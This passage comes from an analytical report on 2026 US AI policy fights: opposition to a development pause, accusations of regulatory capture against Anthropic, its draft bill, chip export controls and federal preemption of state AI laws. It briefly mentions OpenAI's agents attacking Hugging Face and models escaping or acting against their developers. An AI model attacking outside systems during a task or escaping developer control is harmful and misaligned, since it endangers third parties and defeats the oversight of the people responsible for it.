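| Ten House members | For votes on oversight bills | Safety; national security; distrust of companies' own testing |
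| Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar | For a pause and a ban | Safety; distrust of companies |
| Elizabeth Warren | For federal rules | Distrust of companies |

Four of the five opponents gave China as a reason. Three were senior officials, and the fourth, Sacks, had recently advised the president. They mentioned China on at least nine reported occasions between August and October: Trump four times, Bessent three times, and Johnson and Sacks once each.

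Economic growth came up less often. Bessent told the House committee that the administration wanted "the optimal growth rate", according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*. Sanders thought Trump was mainly worried that a slowdown would hurt the economy, and AP reports that the president sees the industry as driving the stock market. Politicians may prefer to talk about China because protecting the country is a more appealing reason to oppose a slowdown than protecting share prices.

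Both sides argued from distrust of the companies. The House members wanted Congress to make rules because they thought the companies could not be trusted to test their own models, while Bessent wanted Congress to be wary of making rules because he did not trust the companies' influence on them. He also wanted the companies to regulate themselves, which makes sense only if the threat of lawsuits is enough to keep them careful.

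### The charge of regulatory capture

Bessent told the House committee that large labs must not achieve "regulatory capture", in which companies shape the rules in their own favour, often to keep competitors out. Sacks has accused Anthropic of this since at least October 2025, when he said its capture strategy was "based on fear-mongering". Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that Anthropic's June proposals for mandatory testing were sure to bring more such accusations.

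In August 2026 Sacks attacked a proposal for an industry body that would test AI models before release, based on the one that supervises American stockbrokers. He said Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis were behind it, and called it a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes him predicting that models would have to queue too, and that "China's gonna win if we do this".

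Delays from a testing queue are a reasonable concern if the testers have too few staff. But Sacks compared the plan to drug and aircraft approval, which he said takes years, while the federal schemes discussed in 2026 involved weeks or months.

His point about competitors is weaker. The financial test in Anthropic's June framework would exempt most start-ups. A waiting period before using a new model for research would also hurt the leading companies most and give everyone behind them time to catch up, which a company trying to protect its lead would not normally ask for.

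Regulatory capture could still happen later, through the details of the rules. *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) reports economist Alex Tabarrok's view that capture usually takes years and happens behind closed doors, whereas the argument over AI is public and most people are wary of the industry. If he is right, a company's private drafts deserve more suspicion than its chief executive's essays.

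### Anthropic's draft bill

One such draft became public on 16 October, when Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress its own AI bill. Under the bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) adds that the risk had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

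Under the draft, the Commerce Department would also need a federal judge's order to stop a model, and no other agency could stop one on its own authority. Outside evaluators would have to notify the department of an imminent danger within 72 hours. Developers could pay the evaluators directly as long as the fee did not depend on the findings. The bill would override state rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*.

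The figures of 50 people and $1 billion also appear in California's SB 53, where they describe the disasters a company must plan for. Anthropic's draft instead uses them to set what the government would have to show before it could act. An attack like the one on Hugging Face would probably not have met that standard by itself. If the draft also covered export-control orders, the Commerce Department would have had to go to court before repeating its June demand to Anthropic.

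Safety advocates were angry about Anthropic's draft AI bill. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and arguably made a dangerous model harder to stop than it already was. Mowshowitz, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* on thezvi, accused the company of using the last months of a Republican Congress to get rid of state laws in exchange for very little enforcement.

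Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher, viewed the bill more favorably. He called it "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier labs had offered, though he thought new bills should go further than one introduced in July. He also suggested a respectable motive for requiring a judge, which was that Anthropic had reason to worry about a president who disliked a particular AI company and could easily abuse the power to shut down its models.

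Anthropic first told Politico that these were "sensible policies" it had promoted since June. thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes a longer, later reply from Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs. He said the company had shared the draft with a few congressional offices as a basis for discussion, and that the draft left out some of what Anthropic wanted. He wrote that any override of state law should be narrow, "even scalpel-like", but that Anthropic also had to consider members of Congress reluctant to pass a bill that put no limit on state or federal regulation. He promised to revise that part and make clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and for shutting models down.

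Mowshowitz was not satisfied, because Anthropic had always said that only a very strong federal standard would justify overriding state law, and he did not think this was one. The American Bazaar (2026) reported that the company had told Congress in June not to block state rules without a "rigorous" federal law.

The draft is better evidence for the safety advocates' complaint than for Sacks's. Anthropic asked for fairly light duties, along with protection from the government and the states, whereas a company trying to shut out competitors would ask for heavy duties that only it could meet. Anthropic also spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. This looks like a large company seeking rules it can accept while its chief executive publicly asks for stricter ones.

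The criticism seems to have had some effect. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei wrote in his November essay that a federal law should be "primarily" a floor, with states "free to go further in most areas". He also said that complying with the law should not protect a company from lawsuits.

### After the November essays

Amodei's second essay appeared 11 days after Anthropic's stock-market debut, which raised $81.3 billion. The timing gave critics another reason to look for a commercial motive, although news that the next model will be late is unlikely to please new shareholders.

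Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video start-up Argil, called the plan "Skynet with a press office", after the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he objected that Amodei wrote pages about making AI trustworthy and nothing about the officials who could switch it off. This objection is stronger than the one about China because it applies even if China stops. Anthropic's demand for a court order in October was one possible answer, and safety advocates had just attacked the company for making it.

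Anthropic had paused new frontier releases, but other companies continued theirs. Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, the last on 18 November. One of its managers, Logan Kilpatrick, had said in September that the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement". According to thezvi in *AI #197*, OpenAI had also released a new frontier model, GPT 6.2 Astra, by the first week of December.

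In Congress that week, Sanders called AI development a national emergency. Warren cited a Senate hearing at which Nvidia's Jensen Huang faced questions about a possible leak of advanced chips to China, and said his conduct showed that technology billionaires could not police themselves. AP's account of the debate on 4 December mentions neither of the November essays.

### Whether the warnings moved legislators

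The warnings made it respectable to discuss a wider range of measures. By December, proposals for a permanent ban on superintelligence, a federal AI department and compulsory "kill switches" were circulating in Congress, and AP reports that some Republicans had backed proposals to slow development. Politicians outside Congress also wanted to be seen acting. In September Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, announced a plan to regulate AI, and Newsom ordered California to speed up a law on independent oversight of AI companies.

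The measures with the most support had changed much less. AP lists the leading ideas as federal safety standards, independent evaluation, incident reports and transparency, and most of these were already in the FRONTIER Act when Trahan and Obernolte introduced it in July. Some of the legislators who pushed hardest in September had been working on AI for months or years. The attack and the warnings gave them a reason to hurry, but there is no good example of a prominent opponent changing sides because an AI executive asked for a slowdown.

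The executives may not be the main reason for the change in mood. Nat Purser, whose institute campaigns for compulsory audits, told AP that she was more hopeful about a federal law than a year earlier because the public had become more engaged and states had been passing their own laws. The House members' letter relied on the attack and on companies' admissions about their agents, which are harder to dismiss as marketing than an essay.

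It is also unclear how much the China argument influenced the refusals to slow AI. It mattered most for Johnson, who accepted that there was a problem and gave China as his reason for refusing a moratorium. Trump thought the danger was a hoax, so he would probably have refused to slow down even if China had no AI companies. For him the argument may have been a way to defend a decision he had already made. If so, even a verified promise from Beijing to slow down would not persuade him to do the same.

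Trump's refusal had not faced a real test by 4 December, because Congress had not sent him a frontier safety bill to sign or veto. The commentator Bill O'Reilly, an acquaintance of Trump, said on 1 December that he would be surprised if Trump vetoed a bill regulating AI, but that is only one person's guess.

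## When arguments about China help restrictions pass and when they block them

In September, Speaker Johnson refused a moratorium on AI development because he feared that China would pull ahead. On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave much the same reason for restricting an American company, Nvidia. "Losing this race is not an option," he told its chief executive, Jensen Huang, according to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026). If advanced chips were reaching China, he added, "that door must be slammed shut".

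### Chip controls since 2022

In October 2022 the Biden administration began requiring a licence to export to China the most advanced AI chips and many of the tools for making them. A year later it extended the requirement to shipments anywhere in the world if the buyer was headquartered in China. The rules did not clearly stop a Chinese company from renting time on chips in someone else's data centre. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), data centres sprang up in Southeast Asia to sell that service, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips.

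The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, writes these controls under a 2018 law and can tighten or loosen them without another vote in Congress. After Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip in China, the department approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026, Lau and colleagues report. If all of them were as fast as an H100 and worked together at 40 per cent of full speed, they could perform 10²⁶ operations in a little over three days. None had shipped by May, and Nvidia has since halted H200 shipments to China. Still, the administration was willing to help China catch up, even though it rejects a slowdown on the grounds that China might overtake the United States.

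BIS restricted chip renting in November 2026. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives companies headquartered in China more than a set amount of computing power. A data centre that already has the chips also needs permission before it starts renting them out on this scale. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance", an official measure of chip speed, or about 760 advanced chips. At 40 per cent of full speed, 760 H100s would need more than a year to perform 10²⁵ operations. The United States therefore has a binding limit on compute for AI, but it applies to Chinese customers and is far stricter than anything proposed for American developers.

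### The AI Diffusion Rule

Biden's officials had issued a much broader rule a week before they left office. The AI Diffusion Rule required a licence for advanced chips worldwide but exempted 18 allies and most small orders. In each other country, buyers without special approval could import a combined total of about 50,000 advanced chips, according to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The cap doubled if the country's government matched American export controls. A country that put all 50,000 chips in one place could still have performed 10²⁶ operations in about two months, so the caps would have kept most countries behind the frontier without shutting them out of AI.

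The rule also put export controls on model weights for the first time. Companies needed a licence to send a closed model's weights outside the allied group if the model was trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and officials would refuse applications by default (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, 2025). Biden's executive order on AI safety had only required companies to report at the same threshold. The Diffusion Rule could go further because export law already let officials refuse a licence, but no law let them block training. The rule did not restrict training or use within the United States, and it exempted open weights, which anyone in China can download.

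Supporters and opponents both appealed to competition with China. Biden's officials said the rule would stop smuggling and keep frontier training at home. Chip companies replied that countries under a cap would turn to Huawei. European officials also objected, because only ten of the EU's 27 members were on the list of exempt allies.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would withdraw the AI Diffusion Rule and not enforce it in the meantime. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) argued that the new requirements would have stifled American innovation. Because China was already under tight controls, most of the extra burden fell on friendly governments and American sellers, and it was hard to accuse all of them of helping Beijing.

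### The chip bills and the Nvidia hearing

In 2025 Republican Senator Jim Banks proposed the GAIN AI Act, which would have let American companies buy AI chips before Nvidia could sell them to China. Amazon and Microsoft reportedly supported it, but Nvidia and the White House got it removed from the annual defence bill. A year later, a tougher bill that Banks sponsors with Elizabeth Warren and two other bills are close to passing as part of the next defence bill.

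The AI Overwatch Act, as introduced in the House, would have given Congress 30 days to block certain licences for chip sales to China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 2 in January 2026 (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). The newer text would ban sales to China of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell line, which is one generation ahead of the H200. Eastland (*US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*) reports that the ban would last at least 18 months, whereas Lau and colleagues describe it as permanent.

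The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require tracking of exported advanced chips. The chip industry's trade association called this "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", as quoted in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026). Nvidia then announced that some of its overseas cloud customers would have to use Nvidia software that can report where its chips are, which makes the technical objection harder to believe.

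The Match Act covers chipmaking machines. American officials would first negotiate with allies and then impose controls on foreign suppliers such as ASML of the Netherlands, which expects about a fifth of this year's revenue to come from China. Negotiators softened one provision so that foreign companies could still service restricted machines in China with U.S. government permission.

White House officials helped write parts of AI Overwatch without endorsing any of the three bills, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Scott, the last congressional leader whose approval the bills needed, gave it shortly before he opened the hearing with Huang on 3 December. Both chambers still had to pass the defence bill, and Trump had to sign it.

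The bills had gained much of their momentum from a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company and large Nvidia customer under investigation over whether it smuggled chips to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

At the hearing, Huang publicly acknowledged for the first time that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, according to WKYU's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Representative John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, said Nvidia's conduct had "endangered America's lead in the AI race" (KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee*, 2026), the same accusation technology companies had made for years against people who wanted to regulate them.

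Trump defended Huang online during the hearing, mainly on economic grounds. Nvidia had lost about $1 trillion in market value after Huang briefly resigned in November, and Trump wrote that he did not want to preside over a financial collapse. The committee is also pursuing the administration. Mollman and Feldman (2026) report in *Jensen Huang hearing* that it authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

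A duty to protect model weights from theft, which Wiblin thinks could survive a veto, should be even easier to pass, because American companies would only have to pay for better security. The Diffusion Rule would have set security standards for storing advanced closed weights abroad, but they never took effect. Those standards also didn't match the danger well, since Chinese spies can steal weights from data centres in the United States too.

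### The ten-year bar on state AI laws

The China argument failed most clearly when people used it to prevent regulation. In May 2025 the House passed Trump's budget bill with a clause that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Senator Ted Cruz and other supporters said that fifty different sets of rules would slow American companies down in the race with China. The Senate's version tied the ban to federal broadband funding.

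Forty state attorneys general from both parties opposed the ten-year bar, as did 17 Republican governors, who did not want the federal government to cancel their states' laws. Children's safety groups worried about chatbots, and musicians worried about software that imitates their voices. Tennessee had passed a law against such imitation in 2024, and its Republican senator Marsha Blackburn wanted to keep it. Cruz offered her a five-year version with exemptions for children and performers. She accepted, then backed out a day later because she thought the exemptions were too weak. The AI companies were not quite united either, since Amodei had called a ten-year bar far too blunt.

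The Senate removed the clause on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Opposition to the clause was weaker than that margin implies, because even Cruz voted for removal once he knew he had lost. Budget bills are exempt from the filibuster and Democrats held 47 seats, so only four Republican votes were needed to remove it, and Blackburn and Josh Hawley already supported removal.

These opponents could point to a law that protected people in their own states and ask what would replace it, since the bill offered no federal rules in exchange. They did not have to show that China was harmless. Most of these laws also dealt with uses of AI in areas like fraud or hiring, so senators could keep them without feeling that they were slowing the training of frontier models.

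### Preemption after the vote

After Republican leaders failed to attach preemption of state AI laws to the defence bill late in 2025, Trump issued an order against those laws in December. The order created a Justice Department task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge them and threatened broadband funding, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The order also asked for a bill to override state laws but told officials to exempt child safety laws, so the White House had evidently learned from the vote.

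A legislative framework followed in March 2026. In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a policy under which federal rules would implicitly override conflicting state laws, such as Colorado's. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, says the commission has no such power. No court had tested the theory by late November.

The threat of federal action may have mattered anyway. Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, before any judge had ruled on the lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department. But its governor had disliked the original law from the day he signed it, and the legislature had already delayed it once, so federal pressure was probably not the main cause. Connecticut's governor, by contrast, signed a broad AI law even though the Computer & Communications Industry Association had asked for a veto, according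 to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

In Congress, supporters of preemption have had to offer more and more for it. The ten-year bar offered the states nothing in return. The Obernolte–Trahan draft of June 2026 combined a three-year bar with federal rules for developers, though Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that one safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding duties in only three areas: risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. Trahan's November outline would allow stronger state laws even in those areas. Someone would still have to decide which laws count as stronger, and companies could sue over each one.

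Appeals to states' rights may protect state laws on children's safety better than state laws on frontier AI. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, wants states to keep authority over deepfakes, fraud and children's online safety while the federal government handles catastrophic risks that cross state lines (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). This would leave rules on the most capable models to the federal government, where the China argument is strongest. Fiefia's own bill doesn't entirely fit that division, because it would make AI companies in Utah publish safety protocols and report incidents.

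### Which conditions fit the cases

| Measure | Who bears the cost | Effect on American AI development | Other interests involved | AI and chip companies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip controls since 2022 | China, American chip sellers | Little | Chip revenue | Divided | In force, loosened and tightened several times |
| AI Diffusion Rule, 2025 | Most countries, American sellers | Little | Relations with allies | Mostly against | Withdrawn |
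| GAIN AI Act, 2025 | China, Nvidia | Little | Chip revenue | Divided | Removed from the defence bill |
| Three chip bills, 2026 | China, Nvidia, foreign toolmakers | Little | Spy scandal, stock market | Divided | Agreed for the defence bill |
| Ten-year bar on state laws, 2025 | States and the people their laws protect | Meant to speed it up | Children, performers, states' rights | Mostly for | Removed |
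| SB 1047, 2024 | American developers | Some delay | Open-source software | Divided | Vetoed |
| Executive Order 14110, 2023 | American developers | Very little | Party loyalty | Divided | Revoked |
| Moratorium on development, 2026 | American developers | Very large | Economic growth | Mostly against | Rejected by the White House and the Speaker |

Both supporters and opponents of a restriction can use arguments about China. A sponsor can say that a bill hurts China, and a chip company can say that the same bill will drive customers to Huawei. The theory that these arguments help measures that hurt China and hinder measures that hurt American developers fits the chip controls and the refusal of a moratorium. It doesn't explain why the GAIN AI Act, which was aimed at China, failed, or why the Diffusion Rule lasted four months.

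How much a measure would slow AI development explains its fate somewhat better. No federal measure that would slow it noticeably in the US has come close to passing. But Trump cancelled even Biden's light reporting rule, so having little effect on speed doesn't protect a measure. Senators also kept the state laws despite being told that those laws would slow the industry. The industry association's economist later estimated that overriding them would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, but that figure depends on the association's own assumptions about how fast businesses would adopt AI.

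There is almost no evidence on whether reciprocity helps restrictions pass, because none of these measures would have bound China and the United States equally. Chip controls passed without it, so it seems to matter only when a measure burdens Americans. The objections Casar heard to an American pause without an international agreement suggest that a joint pause would lose fewer votes, though how many fewer is unknown. The reciprocal steps that Trump and Xi have agreed to, such as the incident channel, don't slow either country down.

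Support from a second interest explains more of a measure's success, and it best explains the vote on state laws. It also fits the local votes against data centres, because residents cared about their electricity bills. In the chip dispute, both sides had such support. The spying allegations gave senators a reason to act that was unrelated to theories about AI, while the value of Nvidia's shares gave Trump a reason to protect the company.

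Unity among companies is a poor predictor of the outcome. Most of the industry wanted the ten-year bar and lost. Nvidia defeated the GAIN AI Act, even though several large technology companies supported it, because Nvidia had the president's help.

The GAIN AI Act and the AI Overwatch Act offer the closest thing to a controlled comparison. They shared a leading sponsor and a concern about Chinese access to chips, and both depended on the annual defence bill. Nvidia's credibility collapsed between the two, but Democrats had also won the midterms, Nvidia had stopped counting on revenue from China, and Trump had said repeatedly that China should not get Blackwell chips. The scandal may therefore have been decisive, or it may only have sped up a bill that had already passed a committee 42 to 2.

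Eight cases are too few to settle much, particularly when people choose the explanations after seeing the results. A law on protecting model weights would be a useful test because it would hinder Chinese spies and hardly slow anyone else down. If it fails in the next Congress, the pattern is weaker than it looks.

### Trading chip controls for a slower pace

Some people who want slower AI development support tighter chip controls because the controls would give the United States time to spare. Amodei combines slower development with tighter controls in his September essay. If cutting China off from American chips increased the U.S. compute lead to about 18 months, as estimated earlier, the United States could halve its own compute and still lead by about 15 months, more than it does now.

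A cap on American training would take effect immediately, while Chinese companies would keep their existing chips for years. Controls on renting chips work faster than controls on sales because they can apply to chips that have already left the country. Even so, a slowdown that began on the same day as the new controls would shrink the American lead before the controls widened it.

The pairing is also meant to win votes from people who worry mainly about China. In her opening statement on 3 December, Warren called for limits on chip sales and said Congress needed to "rein in unlimited development" of AI. Scott and Banks want the chip controls but have offered no concession on the pace of AI development in return, and none of the three chip bills limits an American developer. Once the bills are law, supporters of a slowdown will have less to trade. A real bargain would put chip controls and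 a slowdown in one bill, perhaps with a training limit that lapses if the American lead becomes too short. The two sides would then have to agree on how to measure the lead.

The main objection to controls is that they make China less willing to cooperate. Chinese commentators already describe American talk of a slowdown as containment, and new controls give them evidence. One piece of evidence against this objection is that Trump and Xi still met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the rule on renting took effect. But they discussed only measures that required little of either country, so the meeting doesn't show whether Xi would accept a limit on training while Chinese companies could not buy chips.

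Controls may also encourage China to build a separate chip industry. A former congressman writing in Townhall compares them to a 1998 law he voted for, which put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts. He notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. Those numbers overstate Huawei's strength, because its chips are slower than Nvidia's. China had also wanted its own chip industry long before 2022. But a separate industry would make a treaty harder to verify, because inspectors would want to count the output of a few well-known factories, and new Chinese factories would be much harder to watch.

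Tracking devices might help inspectors if both governments trusted the devices, but Beijing has little reason to trust American ones. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 chip contained a hidden way to track it or switch it off. Nvidia denied that it did.

Supporters of the pairing could answer that chip controls give the United States something to concede in a negotiation. That argument holds while BIS sets the rules, because a president can offer to relax them. If Congress writes a ban into law, the president can no longer promise relief without its approval.

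### What a security justification costs

If people who want AI restrictions for safety reasons argued for all of them on national-security grounds, they would gain votes but also get a different kind of rule.

Export law keeps licence applications confidential, so the public did not learn how many chips the Commerce Department had approved for China until the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee released the records in November 2026, at least six months after the approvals. If a safety rule were run with the same confidentiality, outside researchers could not tell whether officials were enforcing it.

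Security officials also choose which dangers matter. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) justifies the Diffusion Rule by the risk that AI could help with military and intelligence work, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and mass surveillance. These are all cases of people misusing a model. Keeping a model's weights out of China does nothing to prevent the model from acting against its developer's wishes.

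The chip bills have the same limitation because they restrict what foreigners can get. None would have applied when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Passing the bills could even make it harder to pass rules about accidents. Scott told Huang that "sitting this race out is not an option". A senator who votes for chip controls on that principle will find it awkward to vote for a slower pace at home a few months later.

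Finally, a president can often undo security rules as quickly as he makes them. The government withdrew the Diffusion Rule and took 18 months to issue the rule on renting computing power that partly replaced it. The new rule may not last either. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had previously advised that export controls did not cover renting out computing power, and had supported a bill that would give it the authority to control it. The administration was also divided over the rule. When BIS (2026) announced the rule, it said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. A data centre that loses Chinese customers could challenge the rule in court, and a president who wanted a trade deal could withdraw it.
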